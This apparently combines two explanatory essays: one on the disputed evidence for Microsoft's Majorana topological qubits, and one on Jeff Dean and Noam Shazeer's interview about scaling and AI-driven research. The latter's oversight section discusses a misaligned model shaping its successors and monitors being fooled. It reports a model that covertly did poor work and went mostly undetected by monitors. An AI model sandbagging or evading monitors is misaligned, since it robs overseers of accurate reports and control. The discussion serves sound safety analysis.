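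Nayak spoke the day after Legg, to a packed hall. The Z measurements jumped clearly between two values. The X measurements looked like noise, and Nayak acknowledged that the two values weren't visible to the naked eye but said statistical analysis revealed them. Eun-Ah Kim of Cornell wasn't convinced. Sankar Das Sarma of the University of Maryland, who helped propose looking for Majorana states in such wires, found the Z data persuasive. But he told Science News that "people of goodwill could disagree" (*Physicists are mostly unconvinced by Microsoft’s new topological quantum chip*, 2025), and he wanted disorder in the wires to fall by another factor of two.

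### Majorana 2

In June 2026 Microsoft announced a second chip, which used lead instead of aluminum. Nayak reported in *The Majorana 2 quantum processor* (2026) that qubit lifetimes averaged 20 seconds, more than 1,000 times longer than before. He also said Microsoft had halved its timeline and now aimed to build a practical quantum computer by 2029, the last of the years Nadella had mentioned.

The 20 seconds is a Z lifetime. The accompanying preprint, *20 Second Parity Lifetime in an InAs-Pb Tetron Device* (2026), reports measurements of one wire of one tetron. Nayak had given the first figures for both the X and Z measurements on Aaronson's blog, and a July preprint, *Distinct Lifetimes for X and Z Loop Measurements* (2025), updated them.

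| Reported | Superconductor | Z lifetime | X lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Aluminum | About 10 milliseconds | About 5 microseconds |
| July 2025 | Aluminum | 12.4 milliseconds | 14.5 microseconds |
| June 2026 | Lead | About 20 seconds | Not reported |

Z errors happen when a stray electron enters a wire, and the larger gap in lead seems to have made this much rarer. Microsoft attributes X errors to a slight overlap between the zero modes at opposite ends of a wire, which creates a small energy difference between even and odd parity. The new preprint reports that this difference is below 1 microelectronvolt, the limit of the instruments' resolution. An energy difference *E* turns a superposition through a full cycle in a time *h*/*E*, where *h* is Planck's constant. At 1 microelectronvolt, a cycle takes a few nanoseconds, while operations on the qubit take about a microsecond.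 Superpositions might still last much longer in the new device, but Microsoft's limit is too loose to show whether they do.

Legg told Scientific American in *Microsoft’s new quantum computer chip has a fundamental problem* (2026) that a striking result in one device may be a random artifact that never appears again. He wanted data from many devices, but the preprint had data from only one.

### The coding errors

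On 24 June *Nature* published a peer-reviewed critique by Legg, *On the robustness of topological gap detection via transport* (2026), with Microsoft's reply. Legg had submitted the critique fifteen months earlier. He analyzed the conductance data behind the February 2025 paper, which the authors had put in a public archive but hadn't shown in the paper.

He found two errors in Microsoft's code. To find the gap, the code was supposed to compare the conductance at each positive voltage with that at the matching negative voltage, but it paired the readings by their place in the list instead of by voltage. For one set of measurements, the list ran from −66.18 to +63.64 microvolts, so the paired voltages didn't match. The second error was in the plotting code, which highlighted only the largest region that passed.

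When Legg corrected both errors for one of the two devices, several regions passed. Microsoft had measured parity at a magnetic field of 2 tesla, which now fell in a minor region, and hadn't tested the larger ones. This matters because a reviewer had asked whether the experiment had failed anywhere else, and its researchers had answered that they had investigated the only region that passed within the range they explored. Legg also found that in the other device, a different setting of the contacts made the protocol classify the same region as having no gap. He thinks ordinary quantum dots, formed by accident in the wire, might explain the parity signal.

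In its reply, Microsoft concedes a "minor off-by-one-pixel bug". Correcting it moves the estimated gap by less than 5 microelectronvolts at more than 96% of points, adds one new region in one device, and still leaves a gap where the team measured parity. A shift of nearly 5 microelectronvolts would not be trivial, since good aluminum devices had gaps of only about 30 microelectronvolts. The team says its statement to the reviewer was accurate because the other regions lay outside the range where it had explored parity.

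More importantly, Microsoft says that it used the protocol only for tuning and that its conclusions depend on the microwave measurements. In those measurements, the dot's capacitance (its ability to hold charge) jumped between two values in a pattern that repeated as the magnetic field through the loop changed. Microsoft argues that this pattern would not be visible without a gap. The pattern disappeared when the team cut the loop, as expected, and Legg hasn't offered a model that reproduces it.

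That is a good reply to the charge that the wire had no gap, but it doesn't show that the wire was topological. The 2025 paper had acknowledged that the microwave measurements couldn't settle that question alone. Nayak had cited the protocol when he said both wires of the first tetron were in the topological phase. If the protocol is only a tuning tool, Microsoft needs other evidence for its main claim.

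Nayak has also cited DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which advanced Microsoft and one other company to the final phase of a program that evaluates quantum computers. In a statement to Scientific American for *Top quantum computer expert claims Microsoft’s ‘topological qubit’ doesn’t hold up* (2026), he said that DARPA's experts had examined both public and proprietary results. According to Ivezic, the more than 50 evaluators judged whether Microsoft's roadmap was credible enough to pursue, not whether Majorana zero modes exist. Outside physicists can't check the proprietary results.

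### What would settle it

By June 2026 Quantinuum had reported dozens of logical qubits made from trapped ions, while Microsoft had none on its own hardware. So Nadella's prediction that nobody would build a quantum computer of useful size without a topological approach looks weaker than it did in 2025.

In November 2026, the Delft institute QuTech reported controlling a qubit made from Majorana quasiparticles, according to IO+'s *Delft scientists build a first qubit from Majorana particles* (2026). This result strengthens the case that such qubits are possible, but it can't show what is inside Microsoft's wires.

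The most convincing test would be braiding, in which two zero modes swap places. Theory predicts that the swap changes the stored information by a fixed amount, regardless of path or timing, and that the order of several swaps affects the result. Microsoft plans to produce the same effect with a series of parity measurements on two tetrons, which would require reliable X and Z measurements. To rule out a chance arrangement of defects, the test would have to work in many devices, with error rates that fall exponentially as the wires get longer, and a laboratory independent of Microsoft would have to reproduce it.

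## Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer on Google's AI and the future of scaling

Dean joined Google in 1999, when it had about 25 employees, and Shazeer followed at the end of 2000, with Dean as his mentor. In Patel's *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, both men expect AI to speed up its own development, though Shazeer expects a much larger effect than Dean does.

### From spelling correction to chatbots

For his undergraduate thesis in 1990, Dean trained small neural networks on 32 processors at once. One method gave each processor a copy of the network and a share of the examples, and the other gave each processor a different part of the network. Developers still use both. Dean had thought 32 processors would be plenty, but neural networks turned out to need about a million times more computing power to be useful on real problems.

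Google's early language models were simpler. Shazeer's 2001 spelling corrector ran on one machine, and Dean remembers that it could turn "scrumbled uggs Bundict" into "scrambled eggs benedict". A few years later, Google's translation team won a DARPA contest with a system that took 12 hours to translate a sentence, because it made 100,000 disk lookups per word. At about 10 milliseconds each, those lookups would take 17 minutes per word, or 11 hours for a 40-word sentence.

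Dean spent two or three months helping make it practical. The result in 2007 was an n-gram model, a table of how often each five-word sequence occurred in two trillion words of text. He compressed the table to fit in the memory of 200 machines, which looked up all the entries for a word in parallel. By his account, a sentence then took about 100 milliseconds, a speedup of more than 400,000 times. Shazeer doesn't recall ever thinking that n-gram models would become intelligent.

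An experiment in 2012 persuaded Dean to keep scaling neural networks. His team used 16,000 processor cores to train one on 10 million random frames from YouTube videos. The network learned without labels, by trying to reconstruct the frames, and one of its artificial neurons came to respond to cats' faces and little else. Dean says the network was probably 50 times bigger than any before it.

Shazeer then helped invent the transformer, which Google published in 2017. Its attention mechanism lets a model draw directly on any part of the text it is processing. He thinks such ideas were already circulating. He saw predicting the next word as "the best problem in the world" because it is easy to state, the web supplies trillions of examples, and a system that did it very well could do almost anything.

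During the pandemic, well before ChatGPT came out, Google employees chatted over lunch with an internal chatbot called Meena. Dean says Google held back because it judged chatbots as search engines, and they got facts wrong and sometimes said offensive things. Google didn't appreciate how useful they would be for things nobody asks a search engine to do, such as drafting a letter to the vet.

Some people at Google did see the potential. According to Huxiu's *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI，曾为Transformer作者和Gemini负责人* (2026), Shazeer pushed Google to release Meena, couldn't get approval, and left in 2021 to start his own company. Google brought him back in 2024 through a $2.7 billion licensing deal. The delay therefore probably resulted as much from how Google made decisions as from what it knew.

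Patel asked whether Google regretted publishing the transformer, since competitors had built businesses on it. Shazeer said he didn't, because he expects AI to create so much wealth that companies aren't fighting over a fixed amount, but that Google now publishes a little less. Dean said Google puts some techniques into products before publishing them, as it did with night photography on Pixel phones, and that it may never publish the most important ones.

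### Chips, algorithms and data

Shazeer attributes the rise of deep learning largely to the fact that arithmetic takes far fewer computing resources than moving data. Multiplying two *N*-by-*N* matrices takes about *N*³ multiplications but involves only about *N*² numbers. When *N* is 1,000, a chip does a billion multiplications involving three million numbers, including the results. Neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications, so Google built chips for them, called TPUs, and filled the chips with arithmetic units.

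Less precise numbers let engineers fit in even more units. Scientific computing traditionally used 64-bit numbers. Google designed its first TPU around 8 bits, and by the time of the interview some developers used 4 or fewer. Shazeer said this works only if the same people think about chips and algorithms together. An algorithm designer sees low precision as a nuisance and a risk, and will say so if a chip designer asks for advice. Dean's reply is that algorithm designers are "going to have to deal" with it because the model will run three times faster.

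Dean also said that better algorithms and data account for at least as much of the improvement between model generations as better hardware and larger models do. Neither man gave measurements, though both had seen Google's internal experiments.

Google had trained Gemini 1.5 in several metropolitan areas at once. Each training step takes a few seconds, so a 50-millisecond delay between cities hardly matters, provided the connection can carry all the updates in time. Splitting training across sites eases the problem of finding several gigawatts of power in one place.

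Dean didn't think a shortage of text would stop progress. Developers could train on the same text many times while hiding parts of it, which makes the task harder for the model. Shazeer said a person has seen only about a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while Dean said models train on tens of trillions. Patel said this gap could mean either that models have enormous room to improve or that people learn differently.

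Shazeer suspected that models could learn a lot with no outside data, as chess programs do by playing themselves. He said mathematicians don't need any extra input. Mathematics has since provided striking support. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published in December 2026, the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. But these systems had first learned from a great deal of human mathematics, and a computer can check a proof, which is more reliable feedback than most other subjects offer.

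Dean wanted models to work with trillions of tokens in their context window, the input they can consult while answering, because models recall that input more exactly than their training data. A window that large could hold all of Google's code or a person's emails and photographs. But the computation required by standard attention grows with the square of the input's length. Going from a million tokens to a trillion would take a trillion times as much computation, so Dean said it would need new algorithms that approximate attention.

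### The price of a token

Shazeer expected much of the progress in the near future to come from inference-time compute. He imagined a very large model that performs a trillion operations per token, at a cost of 10⁻¹⁸ dollars each:

10¹² operations × $10⁻¹⁸ = $10⁻⁶ per token

A dollar buys a million tokens from the model and about 10,000 from a paperback, so talking to the model is 100 times cheaper than reading a book. Shazeer estimated that it is 10,000 times cheaper than a customer support agent and at least a million times cheaper than a software engineer. He argued that there was plenty of room to make models more expensive and smarter.

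His price per operation is reasonable. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour matches it if the chip is busy about half the time. But models generate text one token at a time, which uses chips less efficiently than training does. To reduce this inefficiency, a small model can draft the next four tokens and the large model can check them together. Reasoning models also produce many tokens that the user never reads. At 100 hidden tokens for each visible one, the model is no longer cheaper than the paperback, but it is still at least 10,000 times cheaper than the engineer.

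Patel asked how much computing the world would need for inference by 2030. Dean multiplied a hundredfold increase from longer reasoning by another hundredfold from more and heavier use, then by ten or a hundred for bigger models. The total is a 100,000-fold to millionfold increase, which explains why he cared so much about efficient chips.

Shazeer started instead from the share of the world economy that people would spend on AI. He said artificial engineers would "almost certainly" make the economy about 100 times larger. That would take 48 years even at Nadella's 10% annual growth, and reaching it by the end of 2030 would require the economy to more than double every year. Shazeer didn't discuss bottlenecks like the ones Cowen described. Dean called the idea an interesting thought experiment but wasn't sure he agreed completely.

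### Ten steps or a thousand

Dean said models could break a problem into five to ten steps and get the whole answer right perhaps 80% of the time. He wanted 90% on problems with 100 to 1,000 steps, and expected this within two or three model generations. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ, so reaching that target would require each step to be much more reliable.

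| Steps | Success on the whole task | Errors per 10,000 steps | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 221 | Starting point |
| 100 | 90% | 10.5 | 21-fold |
| 1,000 | 90% | 1.05 | 210-fold |

The steps in a real task aren't independent. A model that detects its mistakes can go back and fix them, so it can tolerate more errors, but a misunderstanding at the beginning can spoil everything that follows.

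The closest public measure of progress is the time horizon tracked by the evaluation group METR, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If errors occur at a constant rate, a 27-fold longer horizon means a 27-fold lower error rate, which is more than the 21-fold reduction that Dean's easier target requires.

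The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks, and Dean wanted 90% reliability. Under the same assumption, a model that completes 27-hour tasks half the time would complete tasks of only 4 hours 90% of the time. METR found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a 210-fold improvement would take about 28 months.

### A model that grows in parts

Dean's most unusual proposal was to stop retraining models from scratch. He would build on mixture of experts, which Shazeer helped invent. Such a model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that learns to send each token to a few of them. The model can store a lot of knowledge this way but use only a fraction of its parameters for each token. In an early version with one or two thousand experts, Shazeer could see that one handled words for cylindrical objects.

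Experts in current models are all the same size, and their outputs merge again almost immediately. Dean wanted a less regular structure in which some paths run much deeper than others and the amount of computation experts need varies by a factor of 100 or 1,000. Connections would be dense within a chip, sparser between chips and sparsest between cities, because data is harder to move over longer distances.

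Different teams could then improve different parts of the model. A small group might train a module for Southeast Asian languages and attach it to the main model, without taking training time away from programming. A module trained on someone's private data could serve only that person, and a company could have its own module trained on its documents.

To keep such a model from growing forever, Dean would use distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. Each module would have a large version that keeps learning and a small version that learns from it. When the small version caught up, the system would delete the large one, add new capacity and repeat the process. Developers could also distill the whole model into one small enough to run cheaply.

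Shazeer liked the idea but objected that researchers learn what works by comparing complete training runs, which is difficult if the model never stops changing. Dean suggested freezing a version, replacing one module and comparing the two. Shazeer then saw that this might make research faster, since testing a new module takes far less compute than training a new model.

Serving the model would favor large companies. Shazeer said the whole model has to be in fast memory, contrary to the common belief that unused experts can stay out of it, because a data center handles many requests at once and together they use nearly every expert. Dean thought the system could move a rarely used expert, such as one on Tahitian dance, to slower memory and make extra copies of popular ones.

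Google already trained Gemini with Pathways, software that Dean's team had designed partly for irregular models like this, but it didn't yet use the features meant for them. Dean said the approach was still unproven. A year later, Hassabis told Axios in *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) that Google was exploring whether models could keep learning after training, so at least that part of the plan was still research.

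### AI that speeds up AI research

Dean cited Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, as saying that AI models generated 25% of the characters going into Google's code base, with human oversight. By late 2026 AI wrote most of the code at the leading labs. Writing code is only part of research, and Dean hoped that within a year or two of the interview a researcher could describe an idea and have AI set up the experiments.

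Patel asked whether AI capabilities might explode once models help train their successors. If Gemini 3 finds better ways to train Gemini 4, he suggested, the wait for a new generation might shrink from two years to six months, then three months, then one. Shazeer answered "quite possibly".

Shazeer reasoned that even a brilliant researcher's surest idea has about a 2% chance of working, so it helps to try a million ideas. Patel supposed that the field has a 10% chance each year of a breakthrough as big as the transformer, and asked what a thousand times more researchers would achieve. Multiplying the two gives 100 breakthroughs a year, assuming the extra researchers don't keep finding the same things.

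They would also need computers. Dean recommended testing 100,000 ideas at a thousandth of full scale and enlarging the promising ones. If a thousandth of the scale means a thousandth of the computing, those tests would use as much as 100 full-scale runs. Improvements also interfere with one another, and Shazeer said combining them fails about half the time.

Dean thought automation might make the search for ideas 100 times faster, but Shazeer noted that experiments at the largest scale wouldn't speed up. If a new generation of models takes 12 months, including four for the final training run, making the other eight months 100 times faster cuts the total to just over four months. That is still much longer than Patel's one month, unless better algorithms also shorten the final run.

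Chips impose a similar limit. Designing one took 150 people 12 to 18 months, and Dean hoped AI would let a few people do it much faster. They could then design for the algorithms needed in six to nine months instead of guessing which would be needed in two years or more. But manufacturing takes another three to five months, and has been getting slower as chips gain more layers of metal. In the meantime, new algorithms can run on existing chips.

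### "A million evil Jeff Deans"

Patel worried that such a feedback loop would leave no time to correct mistakes. A badly trained ordinary model may spread misinformation until developers fix it, but a misaligned model that writes the code for its successors could produce "a million evil Jeff Deans". Dean asked where the training data would come from.

He then answered seriously that AI could explore research ideas, but people would decide which ones went into the core code. This rule is sensible as long as the people understand what they're approving. If AI produces 100 times as many proposals, reviewers must either slow the loop down or approve changes they haven't properly examined.

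Dean also wanted Google to offer models through an interface where it could monitor how customers used them and set limits. That helps against criminals who want to use the models to do the work of a million software engineers, but it does much less about Patel's scenario, in which the dangerous model is already inside the company and working on its successor.

Shazeer hoped that models could check other models, because recognizing a problem is easier than generating an answer. This is often true, as with proofs, and it also works when a large model checks a small one's draft. But the supervisor of a more capable AI would be the weaker of the two, and the AI might be trying to hide something. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its monitors had mostly missed a model covertly doing poor work.

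Patel pointed out that AI would eventually write much of the checkers' code as well. He asked what Dean and Shazeer would want to know before letting Gemini 4 help with AI research, but neither named a specific test. Dean had earlier compared the task to writing safe aircraft software, a field with a good record. Patel replied that nobody puts a 737 in a box with a lot of computers and gets version 1,000 back a couple of years later.

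### After Google

Shazeer left Google for OpenAI in June 2026 to lead its research on model architecture, according to Huxiu. Dean left in August to found Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. Google became its investor and cloud partner, as Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

Discovery Loop is trying to build what Dean described to Patel. It plans to automate the cycle of proposing, running and learning from experiments, starting with machine learning, and to use the results on its own systems first. In December, Dean (2026) reported in *Our Seed Round* that the company had raised $1.2 billion, employed 43 people and run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops. He said its staff were at least ten times as productive as people he had seen elsewhere, but didn't say how he measured this. He also didn't explain whether people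 approve the changes AI makes, the safeguard he had proposed to Patel.

Discovery Loop believes its method can work on any scientific or engineering problem with measurable results, but how quickly and cheaply those results can be measured matters a great deal. Zitnik (2026) observes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that automated search has done well in mathematics and programming, where checking a candidate takes very little time or money. In biology, each test is slow and expensive and gives only a partial answer.

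Patel has moved closer to Shazeer's view. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In his November essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its progress in mathematics. AI research lies somewhere between mathematics and biology, since a small experiment may take an hour but a full-scale training run takes months. Patel's forecast therefore depends heavily on how often results from small experiments hold up at full scale.
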